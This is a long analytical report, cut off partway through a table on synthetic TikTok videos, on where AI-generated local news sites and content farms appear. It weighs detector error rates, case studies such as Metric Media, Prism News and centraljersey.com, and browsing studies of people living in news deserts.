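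All of these tests except one small part of Pew's aggregate comparison concern individual texts, but listing farms requires judging whole sites. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, and a researcher checks 15 pages per site and counts a site as AI-written if any page is flagged, about 14% of human-written sites will be misclassified. A method by He and Govindan avoids this by using the spread of scores across 15 pages from each site. With a free detector called Binoculars, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed 1.5% of machine-written ones. With one page per site, it missed 15.2%. One of the false alarms was htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible. That text is so common in language models' training data that the models can predict it easily, and Binoculars treats predictability as a sign of AI.

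The method quickly became outdated. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 sites with the latest version of a commercial AI website builder, and the method detected none of them. It also missed every test site written by several 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It detected all 67 sites when they replaced Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector, but scanning 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 with Binoculars. Anyone who tracks farms over several years with a free detector may see a decline only because the farms are better written.

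For the placement claim, errors that differ between niches are worse than errors that are the same everywhere. On web pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. If two counties each had 1,000 local news pages, none of them AI-generated, and one county's pages were only in English while the other's mixed English and Spanish, the model would flag about 45 pages in the first and 285 in the second. A researcher who didn't correct for this would report more than six times as much AI text in the bilingual county. Visokay and colleagues corrected for it by using the pre-2022 pages to estimate false alarms separately for different kinds of page.

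### Farms per what?

Even a perfect list of farms would not show that they are concentrated in underserved niches. That requires dividing the number of farms in each niche by its population, searches or some other measure of size, and comparing the results with those for well-served niches. NewsGuard's tracker has no breakdown by place or topic. It names 16 languages but gives no count for each. Hindi is not among them, most likely because NewsGuard hasn't looked for Hindi farms.

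A rival count shows how much a list depends on who compiles it. According to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French publication Next, has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French, about 1,500 in English, more than 200 in German and 130 in Spanish. Manach distrusts automatic detectors, so he checks how much each supposed journalist publishes, who owns the domain and which sites share an advertising account. He lists ten times as many sites in French as in English, almost certainly because he searched mainly in French. If NewsGuard used the same definition, it would be missing at least three-quarters of Manach's French sites, even if every site on its list were French. But Manach's count includes sites that exist mainly to sell links, which may not all meet NewsGuard's criteria.

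Counting sites can also exaggerate how many people chose a niche. Fewer than 300 operators launched over 75% of Manach's sites, and some run more than 10,000 each. If one such operator worked through a list of French towns, the result would look like a general preference for small towns. He and Govindan found 18 sites that paid into one advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts between them. Each site covered a single narrow subject, such as eggs, but a subject that narrow can still have plenty of reliable coverage.

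The choice of denominator can reverse the answer. In this invented example, the county has no newspaper and the city has 20 reliable outlets:

| | County | City |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Reliable outlets | 0 | 20 |
| Farms | 2 | 40 |
| Farms per 100,000 people | 20 | 2 |
| Farms as a share of all local outlets | 100% | 67% |

The city has 20 times as many farms as the county, but the county has ten times as many per person. An advertiser trying to avoid farms would care about the total. Farms per person is the better measure for the placement claim, because a city offers operators far more readers and would attract more farms even if operators ignored local coverage. The farms' share of local outlets is misleading here. If ten of the city's other outlets closed, that share would rise from 67% to 80% with no change in the number of farms.

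Chance can also make farms look concentrated in counties with small populations. If farms were scattered at random across the country at the city's rate of 2 per 100,000 people, most counties of 10,000 would have none, but among 500 such counties, about nine would have two or more. Each of the nine would look like the county in the table. A reporter looking for such a county would find one, but it would not be evidence of a pattern.

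In the newspaper audit, the gap in AI use between small and large papers depends on the unit of counting. Across all articles, the rate at small papers was more than five times the rate at large ones. When each newspaper counted equally, the rates were 8.5% at small papers and 5.0% at large ones. The gap shrinks because the large papers that publish the most articles use little AI.

### An audit that could test placement

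A fair test would start with places and then look for farms in all of them. It could work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of counties and record how many reliable outlets each had a few years earlier. The earlier date matters because farms might have helped to close a newspaper.
2. Find local sites in the same way in every county. Search results are a poor source, because a farm with no competitors appears on the first page while an identical one in a city may be too far down to find. A large web archive, matched to place names, would be better.
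3. Have reviewers classify the sites without knowing how well served each county is. They should also check some sites that the detector did not flag, to estimate how many farms it misses in each kind of county.
4. Compare farms per person in served and underserved counties that are similar in size, income and political importance, counting operators as well as sites.

A stronger test would follow counties over time. If thin coverage attracts farms, more of them should appear in counties after a newspaper closes than in similar counties whose papers survive.

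Nobody appears to have published such an audit of AI content farms. He and Govindan come closest in one respect, since they drew sites at random and so know what share are machine-written, but they did not measure how well other sites cover the same subjects. Their method also needs 15 fairly long English pages from each site, which probably excludes many small-town sites. Only 117,069 of the 1,297,346 sites they selected had enough pages. Visokay and colleagues compared sites by how well connected they are, but a site with few links can cover a subject that many other sites also cover. The newspaper audit reports AI use by state, ranging from 2.9% of articles in New Hampshire to 16.5% in Maryland, but it sampled newspapers, so a county without one could not appear in it.

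## Do AI-written local news sites gather where newspapers have closed?

Nobody has shown that AI-written local news sites gather where newspapers have closed. The sites that reporters documented in 2026 mostly appeared in populous areas with working newsrooms, and several used the name of an established paper. The largest study of an earlier network found that the network's sites were spread roughly in line with population. But that study compared only whole states, and the recent cases are too few to rule out a concentration in news deserts.

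### The size of the gap

According to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Medill Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's journalism school, 238 American counties have no locally based source of news. That is 26 more than a year earlier, and the initiative's records, which go back at least five years, show no larger annual rise. Most of the counties that newly lack a local source are in the Midwest.

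The researchers look for any professional, locally based news, project director Zach Metzger explains in Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). They track newspapers, digital sites, ethnic media and public broadcasting, and added commercial television in 2026. Widening the search can only take counties off the list, so it doesn't explain the rise.

Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed in the United States, or nearly three a week. Illinois lost 30 and neighbouring Iowa lost 15. About 5,400 papers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004, and some of them cover very little. The *Southern Illinoisan* has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined, and five counties in its part of the state have essentially no local journalism.

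The 170 newspaper closures came with only 26 additional news desert counties, so most of the papers probably closed in places that kept another news source. Many more places have lost a newspaper than have become news deserts, and evidence about one group does not always apply to the other.

Honest publishers have been slow to start news sites where newspapers have closed. Medill's researchers identified 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026. Fortune (2025), reporting on the previous year's edition of Medill's report, noted that the vast majority of new digital sites were in urban or suburban areas. These publishers probably go where they can find enough readers and donors, and an ad-funded content farm has a similar reason to choose populous areas. Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) describes a 50% drop in traffic to local newspapers'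 websites, which suggests that content farms can also expect fewer visits to local news pages.

Fortune also gave the 2025 report's estimate of how many people the gap affects. About 50 million Americans, or roughly 15% of the population, lived in counties with no local news source or only one. By the figures in Prism News's launch announcement, there were 1,737 such counties, which is about 55% of all American counties. The difference between 15% and 55% matters for any test of placement. Suppose an operator launches 1,000 local sites without looking at news coverage at all:

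| How the operator spreads 1,000 sites | Sites in counties with no source or one | Sites in other counties |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | about 150 | about 850 |
| Equally across counties | about 550 | about 450 |

In the second row, thinly covered counties have about seven times as many sites per person as other counties. The sites are concentrated where news is scarce only because the operator's software worked through a list of counties, and small counties tend to have few news outlets. A newspaper opening or closing would not affect how many of these sites a county has.

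### Metric Media's thousand sites

The best evidence on placement comes from just before language models became common. Royal and Napoli (2020), in *Local Journalism without Journalists?*, studied Metric Media, the largest pink slime network. They took 965 sites from the company's own list and added 34 Illinois sites that shared its servers, funders and staff. Their software visited all 999 front pages daily from 16 November 2020 to 1 February 2021 and recorded about 217,000 different stories.

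Royal and Napoli judged that 97% of the stories were autogenerated. Nearly all of these had "Metric Media News Service" or the name of the site as their byline, and followed a template in which software filled in local names and numbers. To check the labels, Royal and Napoli compared articles made from the same template, ignoring proper nouns and common words. The average similarity score was 0.92, where 1 means that two articles use the same vocabulary. One template, about local petrol prices, produced more than 20,000 stories. Others covered the number of inmates in a prison or the professional licences about to expire.

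The network had one site per 330,000 Americans overall, and the number of sites in each state roughly followed the state's population. North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania had significantly more sites than expected for their populations, and New York had significantly fewer.

Royal and Napoli point out that forecasters had considered the three states with extra sites possible swing states in the 2020 presidential election. That only partly fits a political motive, because Georgia, Wisconsin and Arizona had the narrowest results and none of them stood out for its number of sites. Geography may also have contributed. North Carolina has 100 counties and New York has 62, although New York has about twice as many people. A network that builds its sites around places rather than readers would therefore have more in North Carolina.

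State totals can't show whether the sites gathered in news deserts. A state with 30 sites would have the same total whether they were all in its largest cities or all in counties without a newspaper. Royal and Napoli say Metric Media put many of its outlets in news deserts, but they did not test whether deserts had more outlets than similar counties with newspapers.

A count of sites is also a poor measure of where the network was active. During the 78 days, 637 of the 999 sites published no human-written article of their own. They filled their front pages with stories from elsewhere in the network, mostly from a "hub" site in each state that covered state and national politics. The hubs made up 5% of the sites but supplied 43% of the front-page stories on an average day. The median front-page story was 40 days old when the study began and 110 days old when it ended 77 days later, so the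 typical front page had hardly changed. On the last day, 761 sites had no front-page story from the previous two weeks.

The human-written stories followed the election much more clearly than the sites did. Royal and Napoli compared the three closest states with a group of others:

| | Share of human-written stories about electoral fraud, 3 November to early January | Human-written stories per day, same period | Stories per day afterwards |
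|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 78% | 2.41 | 0.13 |
| Wisconsin | 71% | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Arizona | 76% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Median comparison state | 16% | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The true difference may be larger, because the comparison group included Pennsylvania and Nevada, where Donald Trump's campaign also contested the result. In Georgia, the network published 130 human-written stories while the result was in dispute and three in the following weeks. It already had sites there, so it could add stories whenever the state became important without needing to open new sites.

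Site counts are a poor guide to what an operator wants, because an operator can cheaply register a domain for every town, including towns it may never cover. A better measure of placement would count recent articles for each county, perhaps leaving out any that appear word for word on other sites.

A content farm could also cause thin coverage instead of following it. Metric Media took over the *Mount Vernon News*, an 80-year-old independent newspaper in Ohio. A list of newspapers would still have included it, but when a water main burst in October 2020 and the city told residents to boil their water, the paper did not cover the story for several days. City leaders had to send alerts by text message.

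### More fake sites than daily papers?

In 2024 NewsGuard reported finding 1,265 pink slime sites, more than the number of daily newspapers left in the United States, and said that such sites were filling the void left by closures. The comparison doesn't establish that fake sites move in when newspapers close, though people often cite it as evidence that they do.

Most American newspapers are weeklies. In 2026, after two more years of closures, Medill's researchers still counted about 5,400 newspapers, of which fewer than 900 were dailies. Newspapers of all kinds outnumbered the pink slime sites by more than four to one. Newspapers make up 65% of local news outlets, so there must be roughly 8,300 outlets in total, or more than six for every site on NewsGuard's list.

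Fake local news sites could also have come to outnumber daily papers without anyone launching a new site, because papers kept closing. Metric Media alone had created an estimated 1,200 sites, most of them by 2020. If most of those sites were on NewsGuard's list, newspaper closures largely explain the change.

The main problem is that both numbers are national totals, so they would be the same even if every pink slime site covered Los Angeles. To show that the sites are filling a void, NewsGuard would need evidence that they cover the places that lost newspapers and that people there read them.

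### Local sites in 2026

Metric Media's templates drew on public data such as prison populations and petrol prices, which are available even for a county with no reporters, so in that respect they suited news deserts well. Most of the AI sites that reporters described in 2026 relied on other people's articles, so they needed working journalists somewhere nearby.

Prism News, the startup with more than 200 sites, is the clearest example. Its northern Michigan site appeared "seemingly overnight", according to Interlochen Public Radio's *Fake News* (2026). The site covered subjects as small as one resident's chicken farm, which people usually expect only a local reporter to write about. Critics questioned the accuracy of its rewritten stories, but the best documented falsehood is the invented staff.

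The site covered Grand Traverse County, which contains Traverse City, the main city in that part of the state. The county would have been a sensible choice for an operator who needed plenty of stories to rewrite and enough people to read them. Many emptier counties in the American Midwest would have offered less competition.

But this is only one of Prism's sites, and the others may have been in different kinds of places. Prism made the most explicit news desert argument of any operator described here, so it would be useful to check its full list of local sites against Medill's map. A researcher could then see whether its sites were in news deserts more often than they would have been if spread by population. The company closed the whole network in August 2026, as Interlochen Public Radio's *Prism News shuts down network* (2026) reported, but web archives may have kept enough of it for this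 test.

The South Florida Standard operated in one of the largest urban areas in the country. It claimed that its editor-in-chief was Sofia Delgado, a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. Payne (2026), in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'*, found that Delgado and her colleagues were AI creations with fake photographs and biographies full of local clichés. Their few social media profiles dated from early 2026 and contained no posts. Their articles were AI rewrites of stories from real news outlets. The site's administrators said they had not intended to plagiarise.

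South Florida has more than six million people and several established newsrooms, including the *Miami Herald*. The Standard did not concentrate on small towns that those newsrooms might miss. The stories Payne mentions are about the state legislature's budget, deaths at state mental hospitals, and federal health workers who quit to avoid being sent to Guantanamo Bay. The site published only about three stories a day, very few for a business that depends on advertising. That low output makes more sense if the site was meant to look respectable. WLRN reported ties between the site and an online-reputation firm, which also suggests this purpose.

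Binswanger and Comber-Wilen spent months watching four suspected AI sites around Philadelphia: the Northeast Times, the Lower Bucks Times, the South Philly Review and centraljersey.com. All four already had respectable names and were once connected to local papers. The papers that published through centraljersey.com include the *Princeton Packet*, which dates from 1786.

At least three journalists found recent articles on centraljersey.com that they had not written, published under their names with photographs of other people. One of them, Ken Downey Jr., had left almost seven years earlier. Another, Andrew Martins, had not written for the papers since 2018, but his name was on a July 2026 story about a fall in the Dow Jones share index. A fourth journalist, Mark Rosman, is an older white man, but the photograph used for him showed a younger Black man.

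The attraction was probably the old papers' names, since a story about share prices doesn't fill a gap in the coverage of central New Jersey. Still, New Jersey is among the states that have lost the largest percentage of their newspapers, according to Fortune. The case is therefore a better fit for the idea that farms appear where newspapers have declined than for the idea that they appear where there is no news.

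The site may also have reduced the amount of reliable information online about the area, including the history of its towns. Martins, who has won four New Jersey Press Association awards, says that none of the winning articles are still on his page and that most of his other work is gone too.

The group of sites that confused British and American towns shows the least sign of careful targeting. London News North published the story about a school in Enfield, Connecticut, apparently mistaking the town for Enfield in north London. Most likely, software collected articles by place name and nobody checked the results. An operator who doesn't notice which country a story comes from has probably not studied how well local newspapers cover the area. Such errors may be more common for places with little real local news, because more of what the software finds may be about another town with the same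 name.

### AI text in real newspapers

The claim that AI-written sites gather where newspapers have closed assumes that researchers can tell a content farm from a struggling local paper. Small papers use AI more than large ones, which may make them harder to distinguish from farms. Rubin's column *A proliferation of AI-assisted local news sites runs the gamut* describes ethical aggregators and satire as well as sites that scrape other people's work.

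*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* has the most detailed figures, which come from running Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

The typical small newspaper publishes few articles with AI text, unlike a content farm. Among papers with a circulation below 100,000, the average share of such articles was 8.5%, but a few heavy users pulled it up, and the median was only 2.9%. Shares ranged from 0 to 100%.

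Much of the variation depended on who owned the paper. At two newspaper chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, more than 15% of articles contained AI text, while at Hearst the share was below 1%. AI scores also varied by subject, averaging 27.7% for weather articles, where software can work from standard data, and 5.2% for articles on crime and justice. One chain, Advance Publications, used AI in 81% of its weather reports and disclosed this for some of them.

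State rates of AI use do not clearly follow newspaper closures. Maryland, which had the highest rate, is one of the five states that Fortune lists as having lost the largest percentage of their papers. But Alabama (13.9%) and Tennessee (13.6%) also had high rates, and neither is on that list.

The researchers checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated or wrong claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. A county whose only paper relies heavily on AI may therefore be less well informed than it appears on a map of news sources.

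A site listed as a newspaper can itself be a content farm. One newspaper in the sample, the *Argonaut*, turned out to consist entirely of AI-generated articles by AI personas. It was included because the researchers started from an existing directory of newspapers. The same mistake could distort a study of where farms appear. If someone compiling a list of news sources mistakes a farm for a real paper, the county no longer counts as a news desert, and the study misses the gap that the farm was supposed to be exploiting. Medill's requirement that news be professional should prevent some of these errors, but only if somebody checks each site.

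The audit may also have missed many of the weakest papers. More than 4,600 of the 6,175 addresses on its original list dropped out because they were unreachable or had no active feed of new articles.

### Gaps, names and elections

None of the 2026 cases clearly fits the news desert account. The closest match is the older case of the *Ashland Daily Tidings*, whose town had lost its newspaper, although a nonprofit had already begun to replace it. The *Tidings*, centraljersey.com and the Philadelphia sites all had a familiar name to exploit. The London and South Florida sites targeted large populations. Politics explains where Metric Media concentrated its human-written stories. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that posed as local news in key House races in 2026, and politics probably explains their locations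 too.

These cases are weaker evidence against the desert account than they seem. The American ones cover about five places: Ashland, Grand Traverse County, South Florida, Philadelphia and central New Jersey. Deserts make up only 7.6% of American counties, so if farms chose counties at random, there would be a 67% chance that none of the five was in a desert. If each desert county were three times as likely as any other county to get a farm, the chance would still be about 33%.

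These sites are also more likely to be exposed where journalists work nearby. A public radio station in northern Michigan exposed Prism's local site, and a Philadelphia newsroom investigated the sites around that city. Journalists notice when a fake competitor takes their stories or uses a former colleague's name. In the five southern Illinois counties with essentially no local journalism, a fake site could run for years before anyone wrote about it. Most of the documented farms would therefore be close to a working newsroom even if farms were equally common everywhere.

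Newspaper closures make the question harder because each one leaves both a gap in coverage and a trusted name and web address, and a content farm that appears afterward could be exploiting either. The revived *Tidings* appeared almost immediately after the original closed and used its name, which suggests it was exploiting the name. If a farm opened in the same town under a new name, that would be evidence that it was exploiting the gap in coverage.

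Researchers could use the closures of 2025 and 2026 to test the two explanations by following all 170 papers and recording whether anyone revived their names or launched a new AI site in the same county. If farm operators seek places without local news, new AI sites should be more common in counties that lost their only news source than in similar counties that lost one of several. If operators seek the names of closed papers, most of the farms should appear at those papers' old web addresses, and the presence of other news sources in the county should make little difference.

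## Do people in news deserts read more unreliable sites?

The best available evidence suggests people in news deserts do not read many more unreliable sites than other Americans. The largest study compared desktop browsing in counties with and without a newspaper in 2021. It found no clear difference and ruled out an increase of more than about 15%. A smaller study of the 2020 election found no link between living in a news desert and visiting pink slime sites. Both studies predate cheap language models, and nobody appears to have repeated either comparison since.

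### Browsing in counties without a newspaper

*An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) used records from August and September 2021 from millions of people who used the desktop version of Microsoft's Edge browser and had agreed to share diagnostic data. Edge accounted for roughly 10% of American desktop browsing.

For each county, the researchers counted visits to more than 1,300 low-quality news sites and nearly 1,300 pink slime sites. They treated a site as low-quality if at least two of four existing lists named it as a poor source. To allow for differences in population, they divided the visits by all requests from the county's Edge users. Their basic definition of a news desert was a county with no local newspaper, but stricter and looser definitions gave similar results.

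In the median county with no newspaper, low-quality sites got 721 views per million requests. The median was 1,302 in counties with one paper and 1,461 in counties with two or more. Of the ten counties with the highest rates, only one had no newspaper.

Greene and colleagues also estimated the difference between deserts and other counties with three regression models:

- The unadjusted model simply compares the averages.
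- The matched model compares deserts with counties that resemble them in population, income, broadband access, race, education and Republican vote share.
- The state-and-day model controls for the same characteristics without matching. It also allows for differences between states and between days, since people read less news at weekends.

The table shows how many more views per million requests each type of site got in news deserts. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the reported standard errors. These are the ranges of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

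| | Unadjusted | Matched | State-and-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality sites | −18 (−111 to 75) | 24 (−112 to 159) | −19 (−147 to 110) |
| Pink slime sites | −0.09 (−0.52 to 0.34) | −0.30 (−0.89 to 0.30) | −0.09 (−0.37 to 0.19) |
| National news sites | 277 (−454 to 1,008) | 331 (−337 to 1,000) | 973 (479 to 1,468) |

Every interval for low-quality and pink slime sites includes zero, so none of the models shows a reliable difference in either direction.

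The median desert had about half as many low-quality views as the median county with several papers, but the unadjusted averages differ by only 18 views per million. A few deserts probably had very high rates, which can easily happen where there is little traffic. If a county's Edge users make 20,000 requests in two months, one person who opens 200 unreliable pages adds 10,000 views per million, and most counties of that size may have no such person. The low median is therefore poor evidence that people without a newspaper read fewer unreliable sites.

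The researchers also checked which site people had visited in the 30 seconds before they reached a low-quality site. Social media sent slightly fewer people to such sites in news deserts, but the difference was barely statistically significant in the unadjusted model and not significant in the others. Search engines also sent fewer in all three models, but the difference was never significant. Microsoft, which owns the search engine Bing, supported the project and employed two of the five researchers, so it had some interest in that result.

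### How large a difference could the study have missed?

A null result is informative only if the study could have detected a difference large enough to matter. For low-quality sites, the highest upper limit in the table is 159 extra views per million requests, from the matched model, or 11% of the 1,461 views in the median county with two or more papers. The unadjusted model's upper limit is 75 extra views, or 5%.

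These limits may be slightly too low. Greene and colleagues calculated the standard errors as if August and September in the same state were independent, but a county without a newspaper in August almost always lacked one in September too. If the second month added no new information, the matched model's standard error would be about 1.4 times as large, and its upper limit would rise to about 215 views, or 15%. The researchers report that they reached similar conclusions when they grouped the data by state alone.

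So the study is strong evidence that unreliable sites have not overrun news deserts, but it cannot rule out an increase of about 5%.

The pink slime result is very precise in absolute terms. The highest upper limit is 0.34 extra views per million requests, or one in about 2.9 million. At 500 requests a day, that is one extra view every 16 years. The result is much less precise in relative terms, because these sites got almost no traffic anywhere. If counties with newspapers averaged 0.3 views per million requests, the data would still be compatible with twice that rate in news deserts.

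The timing of the data collection also made pink slime hard to find. In June 2021, while preparing a study of Metric Media's sites, the Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found that the sites had been publishing far less since the 2020 election and that some related networks had gone dormant. Greene and colleagues collected their data two months later, so few people would have had a reason to visit these sites.

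### Pink slime during the 2020 election

Moore, Dahlke and colleagues (2023), in *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism*, avoided that problem by studying the months around the election. They searched the web-browsing records of a sample of American adults for visits to pink slime sites. Only 3.7% of Americans had visited one, compared with 39.1% who had visited a known misinformation site and 36.4% a local news site. They found no relationship between living in a news desert and visiting pink slime sites.

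Those who did visit read little. Medill Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* quotes Dahlke saying that the heaviest reader in the data opened ten articles, probably in a single session. By comparison, Stanford University (2023) estimated that 68 million Americans made 1.5 billion visits to untrustworthy sites of all kinds during the same election, or about 22 visits each. Nobody in the pink slime data read any of the automated stories about petrol prices or professional licences, which made up well over half of the sites' output.

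The result on news deserts is less secure than the result on overall readership because so few people visited pink slime sites. Moore and Dahlke (2023) used a nationally representative sample of 1,151 adults for a related study of the same election. With a sample of that size, the pink slime study would have included about 173 people in counties with one news source or none, assuming a 15% share in line with Medill's 2025 estimate. If those people were twice as likely as others to visit a pink slime site, about 11 of them would have done so, compared with 31 of the other 978 participants. The researchers would have had only about an even chance of detecting that difference, and a lower chance if they counted only counties with no news source.

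Penny Muse Abernathy, a researcher who tracked newspaper closures at Medill, objects that visits are the wrong measure because, in her view, these sites exist to publish something divisive enough to spread on social media. In 2022 a Metric Media site called West Cook News falsely reported that a high school near Chicago was introducing race-based grading, and the story spread widely on social media and in national conservative outlets. Most people who heard the claim would never have visited West Cook News, so the site's browser traffic would greatly understate the story's reach. But a story that spreads this way reaches people all over the country, so there is little reason to expect more exposure in news deserts.

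### Can readers tell?

Low readership might suggest that people recognise fake local news and avoid it. Experiments suggest otherwise.

Yale political scientist Kevin DeLuca led a study in which participants viewed both algorithmically produced local sites and traditional news sites. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert* reports that 46% preferred the algorithmic site. Other participants first received a tip sheet advising them to check bylines and look for information about the publisher. They used the tips, but 41% still preferred the algorithmic site.

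According to Tech & Learning's *AI-Generated Pink Slime Is On The Rise. Here’s How To Avoid It*, participants said which site they would prefer to get their news from. Because they were asked about preference, the 46% were not necessarily fooled. Some may have noticed that a site was automated and liked it anyway, perhaps because it had fewer intrusive ads. This would fit with the small effect of the tip sheet, since teaching people to spot fake sites does little to change the preferences of those who don't mind reading them.

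Darr (2023), in *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, tested credibility more directly with a survey experiment that showed participants the same headline attributed to a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station. Participants found the fake website as credible as the real station but the fake newspaper less credible than either. An operator who invents a local outlet may therefore gain nothing by calling it a newspaper, though using the name of a real paper that has closed, such as the *Ashland Daily Tidings*, could still help.

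The Tow Center's study gives a better idea of what happens when people keep using such a site. Ninety people in 35 states and the District of Columbia each spent six days with a site linked to Metric Media, usually the one that claimed to cover the area nearest to them. More than a third liked it at first, often because it looked clean and had no paywall. By the end, more than two-thirds had a negative impression. The most common complaint was that the site had little new or relevant local content. Just over half rated its coverage fair and balanced. Most did not look up who owned the site until the researchers asked them to.

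None of the 90 had come across their site before the study, although the researchers had chosen people who were interested in local news. This explains how people can be poor at judging such sites and still rarely see them. A reader's judgement matters only once they see a page, and in an experiment the researcher shows it to them. If 37 of every 1,000 adults come across a pink slime site, as in 2020, and 46% of those prefer it to a real one, as in DeLuca's study, only 17 of the 1,000 would both see such a site and prefer it. If a popular feed showed the site to 500 of the 1,000, 230 would prefer it, even though no one's judgement had changed.

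A fake site that updates often might also keep more of its readers. The Tow Center's participants mostly gave up on stale sites, and language models make it cheap to publish new stories every day.

### What people read instead

Greene and colleagues found some evidence that people in news deserts read more national news. All three estimates were positive, but only the one from the state-and-day model was statistically significant, at 973 extra views per million requests, roughly the difference between Philadelphia and New York.

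Li and Wagner (2026), in *Partisanship in Context*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared people in counties with different access to local newspapers but otherwise similar characteristics, and found that those without a local paper used less national mainstream news. Lacking a paper also strengthened partisans' tendency to choose liberal media that matched their views, but not conservative media. Dudley (2026), in *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed*, gives the sample as 2,063 people in 295 counties.

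Different definitions may explain part of the conflict. Greene and colleagues counted the 25 highest-traffic news sites as national news, including Fox News, HuffPost and *The New York Times*. Someone who switched from the *Times* to HuffPost would read less mainstream news by most definitions, but the same amount of national news by theirs.

Li and Wagner also found that people without a local paper were more likely to believe falsehoods from their own party's politicians when they relied on partisan media. Wagner told Dudley that much of what partisan outlets publish is accurate, so a county's residents can become less informed without visiting any site on a list of bad sources. Greene and colleagues similarly say of their own results that people who read as many unreliable pages as everyone else may still end up misinformed if they have no local paper to set against them.

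A Medill survey of 1,000 people, half of them in news deserts, found that desert residents relied largely on non-journalistic sources for local information, according to MediaPost's *Starved For News* (2026). Only 15% of desert residents subscribed or donated to a newspaper, compared with 33% of people in areas with plenty of news (Media Confidential, 2026). Non-journalistic sources are not necessarily unreliable. In Marketplace's *Not everyone who lives in a news desert* (2024), the researcher Collier said that the posts residents used for local information contained little misinformation or gossip.

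### What browsing records miss

Greene and colleagues had data only on desktop browsing, which older people do more of. They argue that their comparison still holds if the records are incomplete in the same way everywhere, and they found no significant difference in Edge use between deserts and other counties of similar population. But if people in deserts get more of their news from social media on their phones, desktop records will miss more of what they read.

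Browsing records also miss headlines that people see in a feed without clicking, according to Route Fifty's *Are people getting better at avoiding misinformation?* (2023). The gap could be large. A study of 300,000 Americans by Altay and colleagues, cited in a literature review in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), found that unreliable sites had 3.6% of the web audience for news but 18.5% of the engagement on Facebook from 2017 to 2021. Engagement can differ from exposure, though, because a few enthusiasts can produce most of the likes and shares. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which covers all active American adults on the two platforms, reports that the average user saw relatively little from untrustworthy sources and that a small group saw much more. These national figures don't show whether people in news deserts saw more than others.

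A more serious problem for the study of content farms is that researchers can count visits only to sites they already know about. The choice of list matters even for well-known sites. Moore and his co-authors estimated that 39.1% of Americans visited unreliable sites around the 2020 election in one study and 26.2% in another, probably because the lists or time periods differed.

Incomplete lists could also hide a real difference between places. Suppose a list includes half of the farms people read in counties with working newsrooms, but only a quarter of those people read in deserts, where no journalist is around to expose them. If researchers recorded equal numbers of visits in both places, people in deserts would actually be visiting farms twice as often.

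A list of unreliable sites also misses the AI text that *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found in real newspapers. Small papers use AI most, so people in a county with one struggling paper could see more undisclosed AI writing than people in a county with no paper.

Greene and colleagues also caution that their results are correlations. People's reading habits may have helped to close some newspapers, and counties that lost their papers may differ in ways the controls miss. This makes it harder to tell how a closure affects readers, but it matters less for the exposure claim, which doesn't depend on the cause of any difference.

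### The 2024 election

The closest thing to an update is *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which combines surveys with data on six million website visits by 1,069 American adults. AI-generated untrustworthy sites reached more people than in 2020 but made up a small fraction of visits to untrustworthy sites. The study found no pronounced demographic differences in who visited them.

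The share of people who visited at least one other untrustworthy site fell from about 44% in 2016 to 26% in 2020 and 16% in 2024, according to a talk by Dahlke that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*. But the people who still visited such sites in 2024 did so more often than before. The 2020 and 2024 percentages include phones as well as desktop computers.

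These results suggest that cheap language models had not produced a large audience for AI-written sites by late 2024. They may already be out of date, because NewsGuard's list of content farms has more than tripled since that election. They also don't compare news deserts with other places, and a sample of this size could hardly do so. It would include about 160 people from counties with one news source or none, and probably only a few of them would have visited an AI-generated site. A convincing test would need millions of users, as in Greene and colleagues' study, along with phone data and a current list of content farms compiled as carefully for counties without journalists as for those with them.

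## Which fandoms and video topics attract synthetic channels?

People who run synthetic channels and fan pages mostly choose subjects with very large audiences, such as children's cartoons, professional sport, celebrities and American politics. Reliable coverage of these subjects is usually plentiful but sometimes late, for example when a player has just gone into hospital or a studio has not yet released a film's trailer. Evidence about small fandoms is much scarcer because researchers and reporters have mainly looked at big ones.

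### Kapwing's two studies

Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, has published the most detailed figures on AI video by topic. It counts "AI slop", which it defines as careless, low-quality content generated automatically to collect views and subscriptions or to sway political opinion. In its TikTok study, reviewers counted a video if it had obvious AI-generated visuals, or if it was a low-quality compilation with a clearly AI-generated script and voiceover. This covers more than the output of AI content farms, since a single video with an AI label would count. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes that the judgements were subjective and that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made video.

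Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* uses data from May 2026. The company listed 20 popular categories, chose at least three popular tags for each, and had people check the 10,742 videos featured on those tags' pages.

| TikTok category | Share of videos that were AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
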